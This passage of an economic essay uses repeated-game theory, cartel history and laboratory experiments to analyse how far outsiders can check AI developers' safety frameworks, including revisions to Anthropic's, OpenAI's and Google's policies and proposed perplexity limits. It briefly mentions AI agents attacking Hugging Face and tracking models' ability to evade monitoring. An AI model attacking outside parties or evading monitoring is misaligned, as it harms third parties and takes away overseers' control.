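The advantage would disappear if the audience punished leaks harshly enough. To deter a breach that can be discovered only through leaks, each leak must lose the developer 12.5 periods of business. A committed developer would then earn 0.75, less than it earns with the checkable promise. But if a period is a quarter, one leak would lose the developer about three years of business, and few customers would punish a leak that severely.

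Customers could reward checkable promises instead. If making one brought extra business worth between 0.1 and 0.55 per period, committed developers would make it and opportunistic ones would still prefer a promise they could break. Customers could then tell the two types apart, and would stop buying from developers that made only hard-to-check promises. Opportunistic developers would have to make checkable promises too, and keep them. This depends on customers reading safety frameworks closely enough to notice the difference, but most customers probably don't.

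### When vagueness helps both sides

Economists have a more favourable account of vague agreements. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1998) argue that people leave out terms that a court could easily enforce because some other conduct is visible to both parties but impossible to prove in court. If the contract fixes everything else, neither party can respond to that conduct.

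Suppose a hospital can see how quickly a developer fixes reported flaws, but could never prove in court that the developer was slow. Being slow saves the developer 0.5. The hospital can respond by cutting next year's orders, which would cost the developer up to 0.6. If the contract guarantees more than a sixth of those orders, the hospital can no longer cut enough to matter, and the developer will be slow. Both sides may therefore prefer a contract that leaves the orders open. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

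This is a good argument for letting customers and governments keep their options open, but a weaker defence of a phrase like OpenAI's "where appropriate and practicable". In Bernheim and Whinston's theory, vagueness leaves room to respond to conduct that both sides can see. A loosely worded safety threshold gives the developer more discretion and leaves the audience less sure whether the developer has done anything that calls for a response.

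### Effort follows measurement

A developer also has to divide its attention among its promises. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If working more on one task makes it harder to work on another, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Their best-known example is a teacher paid by test scores, who drills pupils in what the test covers and neglects curiosity and creative thinking. When the neglected task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary and rely on the work people will do without a bonus.

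In the simplest case, suppose that an hour of work costs a developer the same on any task, and that an hour on launch reports earns three times as much trust as an hour on weight security. The developer will then put all the work it does to earn trust into reports, and will do only as much security work as it would have done anyway. The low scores for weight security in Wang and colleagues' study would fit this, though they are weak evidence.

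Better evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy and led its 2026 rewrite. He thinks the old policy had mixed effects on security. It made Anthropic concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that the company therefore invested too little in routine security work that would have guarded against many threats.

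The policy also had a success, according to the same account. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required work from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes this wouldn't have happened without a public goal. A measured promise can therefore get difficult work done, though it takes some effort away from work that nobody is measuring.

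### Promises that are easy to keep

A developer can also avoid punishment by promising only what it would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that many treaties require little, in reply to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states nearly always comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

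In the running model, a deeper promise has a larger breach gain g. Combining the formula for the sustained value with the condition on δ gives the largest g that a signal can deter:

g ≤ δ(q−p)/(1−δ+δp).

The table applies this at δ = 0.9, using the rough values given earlier for each kind of signal.

| Bad signal | Largest breach gain it can deter |
|---|---|
| No report on launch day | 6.7 |
| Running example | 1.9 |
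| Publicly reported incident | 1.2 |
| Public accusation by an outside expert | 0.5 |
| Leak or whistleblower's complaint | 0.3 |

If a developer kept every promise whose breach only a leak could reveal, and did so out of fear of punishment, those promises must have required little. A record of perfect compliance may also mean that the promises required little, as it did for the companies that met the White House watermarking commitment because they made no images or audio.

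### Legal duties and precise wording

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so whatever it writes in the framework can be used against it. Suppose a bad signal about a precise promise now also leads to an investigation that loses the developer 0.5 periods of business, while nobody can build a case on a loosely worded promise. The precise promise earns the developer 0.825 if it keeps the promise and 0.625 if it doesn't, so the law makes the promise much safer for the audience to rely on. But the law also raises the advantage of loose wording for a committed developer from 0.075 to 0.125 per period.

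Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction. After endorsing SB 53, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect, according to Gallagher. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. Gallagher writes for an advocacy group, and a company might have ordinary legal reasons to keep two documents. Still, this arrangement puts the vaguer promises in the document the state can enforce.

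OpenAI took the opposite risk by putting numbered risk tiers in its legal framework, which led the Midas Project to complain about the missing tiers. A lawyer advising another developer would probably suggest leaving such tiers out.

SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. This makes any weakening of a framework visible but doesn't prevent it. Gallagher points out that independent audits wouldn't prevent it either, because an auditor can only check a developer against the developer's own standard, which may be easy to meet. Gallagher would rather have an outside body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. The policy writer Dean Ball disagrees, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good standards now.

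### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set the protections required at each level of dangerous ability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Later versions changed both what Anthropic promised and how well outsiders could check it.

| Version | Main change | Could outsiders see a breach more easily? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three; a required safety margin became a note that Anthropic couldn't yet predict so far ahead | Harder |
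| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the threshold for automating AI research split in two | Slightly easier |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | About the same, but less to breach |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap added | Easier for the new promises |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy came with an unusually frank list of lapses. Anthropic had finished its evaluations three days late and had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending it. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out the model's abilities, and had not designed one set of tests to show the required margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. The new version loosened two of these requirements and clarified the one about autonomy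 tests, and Anthropic began tracking gaps in its testing techniques. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility as well as better tracking, and so it made some of the precise rules that had exposed the lapses less precise.

The May 2025 change is harder to defend on grounds of uncertainty. Earlier wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, whereas version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant and that stopping such insiders was never realistic in the time available. That may well be true, but Anthropic settled the disagreement in favour of the reading that was easier to meet, in the same month that it first activated the protections concerned.

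The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Outsiders could hardly have enforced it, since Anthropic itself decided when a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, the company wrote that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A pause would also have been very expensive, and with the illustrative values above, an expert's accusation can't deter a breach worth more than 0.5.

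Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on the roadmap, Risk Reports and external review. Anyone would notice if a Risk Report failed to appear, so a promise to publish one is easier to check than a promise to pause, but it also requires far less of the company. Later updates helped a little. Version 3.1 clarified that the AI research threshold refers to a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress, and version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, the power to approve its choice of external reviewers.

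An appendix to version 3.0 lists the commitments that apply only if competitors meet the same standard. Breaches of these are harder to detect, because an outsider would need to know what several companies were doing in private. Karnofsky concedes that even Anthropic finds this very hard to know, and he regards the appendix mainly as a statement of intentions.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals and Google's schedule

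In April 2025, OpenAI added a condition to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

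This clause resembles the rule "I take precautions as long as you do", which can keep rivals careful when each can see what the others do. When signals are noisy, they can trigger the clause by mistake. Suppose OpenAI has four rivals, and each independently appears, wrongly, to have released a dangerous model in one period out of twenty. OpenAI would then have an apparent reason to use the clause in about 19 per cent of periods, even if all four were careful.

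If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge an adjustment, the adjustment is easier to see. If it doesn't, the clause makes breaches harder to establish. Weakening a safeguard was once a plain breach, but critics would now also have to show that no rival's release had justified it. The same revision dropped persuasion from the dangers OpenAI formally tracks, so leaving out a test for it no longer breaks the framework.

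Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. The company later replaced this schedule with a judgement about whether an update materially improves performance. Outsiders couldn't have monitored the old schedule closely, since companies seldom disclose these quantities, but an employee or auditor could have checked it using dates and compute figures. Breaches are now harder to detect because the decision to test depends on judgement.

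The dispute over Deep Think illustrates the difference. A week after Google updated that mode in February 2026, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on an unannounced model. If so, this would clearly breach a rule that every new model must have its own published evaluation before users can access it. Google's actual wording, however, leaves room to argue about what counts as material.

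Google also added promises in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if Google skipped a review of an internal deployment.

### The case for judgement

The history so far may suggest that developers loosen their promises to avoid being caught. Karnofsky explains the 2026 rewrite differently, and his explanation deserves to be taken seriously because he had promoted the original approach and accepts responsibility for some of its faults.

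Karnofsky saw voluntary policies as a way to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He never expected them to bring about a long pause. The original design assumed that a model would cross a fairly clear line into danger. But Anthropic activated its protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this grey zone to be wide for other dangers too.

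Some of the promised protections also proved unattainable. The policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to defend its models against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thinks it couldn't do this within about two years without pausing or coming close to it. A pause by one company might have achieved little, because less careful rivals would have taken advantage of it.

Karnofsky adds that the rule distorted the evidence. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have obliged Anthropic to stop, so its staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" (quoted by Gallagher) to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before they did.

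Suppose, with illustrative numbers in the running model, that a declaration would trigger a two-year pause. At δ = 0.95, the developer would lose about 6.7 quarters of business. If it were caught hiding the truth, it would lose its whole future, worth about 18 quarters. Declaring is then better than hiding only if outsiders would discover the truth with a probability above 37 per cent. For a judgement that honest experts dispute, the probability is probably much lower. A harsh rule that depends on the developer's own honesty can therefore leave the public worse informed than a mild one.

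Published reasoning may help discourage breaches that are hard to detect. Karnofsky describes staff at Anthropic who objected to weakening a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next public report. The new reports also gave METR something specific to disagree with in its November review. Anthropic lost little from this public disagreement, which probably made it easier to allow.

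The weakness of this approach is that it relies on people inside the company who care about safety. Karnofsky acknowledges that the new policy requires reports and a roadmap but can't make either of them good, and that a company with no interest in safety could produce empty ones. The hope is that outsiders will compare companies' documents and put pressure on the worst companies, but this requires people to read the documents and customers to act on the comparison.

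Competition also explains more of Anthropic's policy change than the scientific argument does. Gallagher recalls that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Unsettled science can explain why Anthropic replaced its thresholds, but the pause promise became impossible to keep because of what Anthropic would lose by stopping alone. In this model, the promise had little deterrent value anyway. Dropping it did less harm to deterrence than to anyone who had planned around it, including people who say that Anthropic's staff had told them to hold the company to it.

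### Limits that outsiders could measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed more precise promises. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next a typical probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

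OpenAI published its own record of these scores, so competitors can see how far the company has got. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for doing so even though it put the company at a real disadvantage. That disadvantage makes the disclosure more credible.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with the limits loosening as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. The proposal therefore suggests what to measure but does not yet set out a specific promise.

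Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures behind these drawbacks.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining score, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

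Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the number looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, since limiting the stage that people can measure moves effort to the one they can't.

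Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, because developers under a limit would put more effort into the later stages.

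The possibility of cheating is a serious objection to a limit on pre-training perplexity, but probably not a decisive one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model which never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but they would have to read the training methods and data to catch subtler ones. Some cases would be disputable even then, such as a company changing how it divides text into tokens or training its model to predict several words at once. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit is harder to cheat than a promise to write an adequate safety case, and would support one with a reasonable outside adjudicator.

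The formula for depth gives a rough estimate of how much auditors add to deterrence. Suppose that with auditors, a breach is as visible as a missing launch report. The limit can then deter a breach worth up to 6.7 periods of business at δ = 0.9. If companies measure themselves and a cheat has only a 10 per cent chance of exposure, with p still at 0.02, the figure drops to 0.6 periods. Being the first to exceed a limit on the most capable models could easily be worth more than that.

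The temptation to break the limit also grows with time. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once if they broke it. If, for illustration, the gain from a breach started at 1 and rose by 0.5 each quarter, even the audited limit would fail after nearly three years. Raising the limit in small steps would keep the gain down. Limiting research on new pretraining methods would too, and Larsen and colleagues would prefer it, but it would be much harder to check.

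Results also tend to fall just inside a numerical limit. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which according to Gallagher scored 49 per cent on the honesty test, against a limit of 50. That may be a coincidence, and a model at 49 per cent does keep the promise, but it is hardly more honest than one at 51.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring to get as much attention as the usual scores. These quantities relate more directly to the danger but are much harder to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled, but the estimate was so uncertain that if Anthropic had promised to stop at a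 doubling, METR could not have told the public whether it had kept the promise.

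## Evidence from cartels and laboratory experiments

The formulas so far assume that companies and customers know exactly what a threat is worth. Nobody has tested them on AI developers, but economists have tested much of the same theory on price-fixing cartels and on students playing games for small sums of money. Both groups respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts, though they punish in ways that differ from what it prescribes.

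### The railway cartel

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. Congress had not yet outlawed such agreements, so the cartel worked openly and left good records. Its rates repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, found, using weekly data from 1880 to 1886, that changes in demand and costs could not explain these swings. A model in which the railways sometimes switched from colluding to competing fit the data better. Porter estimated that price wars cut rates by about 40 per cent compared with cooperative weeks with the same demand.

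This fits Green and Porter's model but leaves open what started the wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, reexamined the same cartel and found some support for the model's predictions. According to the summary by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Ellison also found evidence that railways had secretly cut their prices and estimated that the threat of a price war was too weak to stop them, which fits the model less well. Nobody cheats in the model, but some of the real price wars probably punished cheating. It is therefore realistic for an audience to treat an incident as partly a sign of carelessness.

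Some rate cuts had nothing to do with suspected cheating. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways once the ice melted, and Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the approach of the lake season helps explain when the cartel lowered its official rate. Unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms mattered too. When lean months are close, members have less future profit to lose by cheating, so only a less ambitious agreement will hold. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment looks a little like this.

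Debt may also have made the railways impatient. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares them with the express companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel never broke down. The railways carried large debts, and their cartel broke down often. This is weak evidence because the two cartels differed in many other ways, but it agrees with the theory that a firm short of money has a low δ. AI developers that borrow heavily to build data centres could be in the same position.

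Cartels in general do better than this one did. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of studies and concludes that many cartels survive. Trade associations that collect and share sales figures seem to help them, which offers some encouragement to people who want outside evaluators to collect and share information on whether AI developers keep their safety promises.

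### Patience and noise in the laboratory

Experimenters can set quantities that nobody can measure in a real industry. In a typical experiment, two students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After every round the game continues with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor δ. When the game ends, each student starts a new one with someone else.

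The simplest prediction, that cooperation under perfect monitoring requires δ to be at least g/(1+g), holds up fairly well. Dal Bó and Fréchette used payoffs with a breach gain g of about 2.6, which puts the threshold at 0.72. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) plots the results for students playing at δ = 0.9 and at δ = 0.5. As the students gained experience, the gap between the two groups widened, with more cooperation at the higher δ. In related experiments, students learned to defect when the theory ruled out cooperation, but only some groups learned to cooperate when the theory allowed it. This is consistent with the folk theorem, which shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium but does not predict that players will reach it.

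Aoyagi and Fréchette added noise in an experiment with 240 students at Ohio State University, with δ set at 0.9. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors 16, while a lone defector earned 28 and left the other player with 15. In the running example's terms, g was 1/3. Neither student saw the other's move, but both saw a noisy number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had, and 16 if neither had. The table gives average earnings on a scale from 0, if both always defect, to 1, if both always cooperate.

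| Typical size of the error | Best symmetric equilibrium | What students earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round, moves visible | 0 | 0.42 |

Earnings fell steadily as the error grew, which supports the central claim that noise reduces what players can earn. But students earned less than the theoretical maximum when the signal was clear and more than it when the signal was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes explain both results. A cooperator who defects by mistake sets off punishment, while a defector who cooperates by mistake raises the other player's earnings.

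The extra cooperation under heavy noise is not very reassuring, because students with the three worst arrangements cooperated less as they gained experience. By the last game, only 41 per cent of them cooperated in the first round, compared with 85 per cent in the other groups. A company with finance staff would probably learn faster than the students did.

The students' punishments were also simpler than those in the theory. Most students compared the latest number with a cut-off and cooperated again as soon as it was high enough. None of their punishments resembled the 15-period suspension that the running example, with its illustrative numbers, requires when a breach only doubles the chance of a bad signal. If real audiences also react only to the latest news, they can enforce a promise only when the signals about it are clear.

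### Slow to punish

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 participants at Harvard played repeated games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. The computer sometimes played the opposite of the move a student had chosen, and the other student saw only the move that was played. This is much like the situation of a careful developer that has an incident anyway.

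In a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which a computer reversed one move in eight, students cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the payoffs allowed no cooperative equilibrium and in 49 to 61 per cent when they allowed one. With those payoffs, students who had seen only cooperation until then cooperated again after their partner's first defection 63 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when the computer never reversed a move. Many students said in a questionnaire that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

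This patience paid. The researchers calculated what each strategy would have earned against the mix of strategies that students actually used. These are the results for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation:

| Strategy | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Defect once after two defections in a row | 29.7 |
| Copy the other player's last move | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | 28.1 |
| Defect forever after the first defection | 24.0 |
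| Always defect | 21.0 |

An audience that abandons a developer forever after one incident is using the fourth strategy. This strategy does badly because it ends a relationship that was usually still good. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful replication of this result.

Leniency can be exploited, however. A player who defected in the first round and then played the forgiving strategy would have earned slightly more than anyone in the table. No students seem to have found this strategy in any treatment where it would have raised their earnings. Developers have more time to look for the equivalent, which is to cut a corner on the first model covered by a new promise and behave well afterwards.

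### When only one side sees the signal

In theory, private signals should make cooperation harder than public ones. Aoyagi and colleagues tested this on 206 students at New York University, with δ = 0.9 and g ≈ 0.36. One group saw each other's moves exactly. A second group saw public signals that were wrong one time in ten. In the third, each student saw only a private signal of the other player's move, with the same error rate. The table's first two rows cover the last four games in each session.

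| | Exact | Noisy and public | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and getting a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |

Students still cooperated when signals were private, and noise did not reduce cooperation, because students adapted by becoming more lenient. In the private group, one of the most common strategies was to defect only when the bad signals so far outnumbered the good ones. This is much simpler than the theorists' random strategies.

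This is encouraging for the banks and hospitals in the earlier example, but two features of the experiment helped the students. Each student faced a single opponent, and after every game both saw the full record of moves and signals, so they could learn how often a bad signal had been a mistake. A developer's customers almost never get such a record.

Larger groups did much worse. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, who put students in small groups and gave them a random partner from the group each round. Students saw only what their own partner did. In theory they could have sustained cooperation, because anyone who met a cheat would start cheating too and the cheating would spread back to the culprit, but cooperation took hold only among students who kept the same partner. In later experiments, people with random partners sustained cooperation only in very small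 groups.

An AI developer's customers are more like the groups in the experiments than the pairs. A customer who has a bad experience deals with the developer again but rarely learns what happened to other customers. The experiments therefore support the case for making private findings public, even though a pair of players can cooperate without public findings.

### Clearer evidence, later evidence and faster reactions

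One experiment supports investigating whether bad luck caused a bad signal. Feinberg and Snyder occasionally falsified the earnings that students saw, and students colluded less when the experimenters never revealed which figures had been false. An inquiry that establishes what caused an incident gives a developer's audience similar information.

*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. Pairs of students at the University of Konstanz saw public signals of each other's moves, each of which was wrong one time in five. In one version of the game, the two signals always matched when the students had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that exactly one of them had defected. With the payoffs used and a 0.8 chance of continuing, full cooperation was an equilibrium in this version, but no cooperative equilibrium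 existed in the other version, where the signals were independent.

Students cooperated 78 per cent of the time with the informative signals and 79 per cent without them. They understood the signals, and about 40 per cent of them defected forever after a mismatch. But some students still cheated, so these punishments were frequent, and cooperation declined faster over the course of a game. Without the informative signals, about three quarters of students cooperated whatever they saw.

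Students in both versions could chat for two minutes beforehand, which probably explains some of the goodwill. But the experiment suggests that better investigations of AI incidents could make audiences harsher without making developers more careful, unless audiences also learn to forgive. The problem is more the permanent punishment than the better evidence, since a short suspension after a proven breach would have cost the students less.

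There is less evidence on delay. Cason and Khan compared groups that saw each other's contributions to a shared fund immediately with groups that saw them late, and found no significant difference. But their games had a fixed length, and the delay was far shorter than the eight months that one of Anthropic's incidents went unreported.

In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had students choose output for competing firms and varied how long they had to wait before changing it. Quick reactions no longer helped the students collude when prices were a noisy signal. This effect is weaker than Sannikov and Skrzypacz's prediction that very fast reactions destroy collusion, but it is in the same direction.

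### The chemical industry's promise

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce an industry that makes a public promise and then judges its own compliance. Responsible Care is a well-studied case. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted this programme in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the programme's early years they assessed their own progress, and the association did little to those that fell short.

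*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that several thousand plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and seem to have been slower.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later re-examined the programme with methods that account for companies choosing whether to join. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), however, they found that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds.

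The main weakness was that hardly anyone punished members with poor emissions figures, even though the figures were public. Accidents differ because they hurt the company itself, by stopping production, injuring staff and bringing lawsuits, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. This is one of several possible interpretations, but it fits the theory, in which a promise that serves the company's own interest has little or no breach gain. If it is right, an AI developer would be more likely to protect its model weights, whose theft would badly hurt the company, than to spend money on risks that fall on the public.

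The case is also a reason not to read much into a developer's adoption of a safety framework. Joining Responsible Care looked like a commitment, but a customer who preferred members for that reason would have chosen companies that polluted no less than non-members. AI developers do face more outside pressure than chemical companies faced from their association, since California can now fine a developer that ignores its own framework.

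### From railways and students to AI developers

The railways and the students had a direct reason to punish. A railway that cut its rates in a price war won back some traffic, and in Aoyagi and Fréchette's game a student who expected the other to defect earned 16 points by defecting and 15 by cooperating. A customer loses by leaving an AI developer and may not have been harmed by the breach. Most of OpenAI's customers were unaffected when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The evidence from cartels and laboratories therefore probably overstates how readily a developer's audience will punish, except where the audience is a rival developer or a government with a victim to represent.

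The stakes in the experiments differ even more from those in AI development. In the same game, a student who defected against a cooperator gained about five cents, and the victim lost 17. Overlooking a first offence was a good strategy partly because the loss was so small. It also suits a late evaluation or a system card that lacks detail, but a single failure of a safeguard against biological weapons could kill a great many people, so waiting for a second failure before responding would be too late. The experiments offer no guidance on harms of that size, which call for prevention through inspection or law rather than punishment afterwards through loss of reputation.

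Developers also get far less practice than the students or the railways did. Aoyagi and Fréchette's students had nearly settled into their final habits by the third game, after roughly 20 rounds. If a round is a quarter, 20 rounds take five years, which is longer than developers have had safety frameworks. The railway data cover more than 300 weeks, and a developer would need about 80 years to face as many quarterly tests of its promises. Developers and their audiences are therefore still at the stage where the students' behaviour was least settled, so how they behave in 2026 may be a poor guide to how they will behave in 2030.

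### What nobody has tested

The formula for the sustained value v has only indirect support. Aoyagi and Fréchette's results confirm that noise lowers earnings, but in their game both players can cheat and punishment hurts both. A developer and its customers are not symmetrical in this way, and none of the experiments described here has one player who makes a promise and many who watch for signs of a breach.

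Three proposals that matter for AI developers also seem to be untested. Experimenters have apparently not compared an audience that judges each signal as it arrives with one that receives several sealed results together, or tested whether an evaluator's right to announce that a company has blocked a finding keeps the company honest. Members of the lysine and citric acid cartels compensated each other for excess sales, but they did so by agreement, so their example does not show whether customers would move enough business from a suspect developer to a rival.

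A laboratory could test the first two claims in an afternoon, with one student as the developer, several as customers and another as the evaluator. The claim that reputations eventually fade is harder to test, because it concerns behavior after a very long record and an experimental session lasts only an hour or two. It may be impossible to test in any experiment how players behave when they believe a decisive lead is near. The closest evidence is the railways' rate cuts before the lakes opened, but the railways knew the lakes would freeze again, whereas a decisive lead could be permanent.
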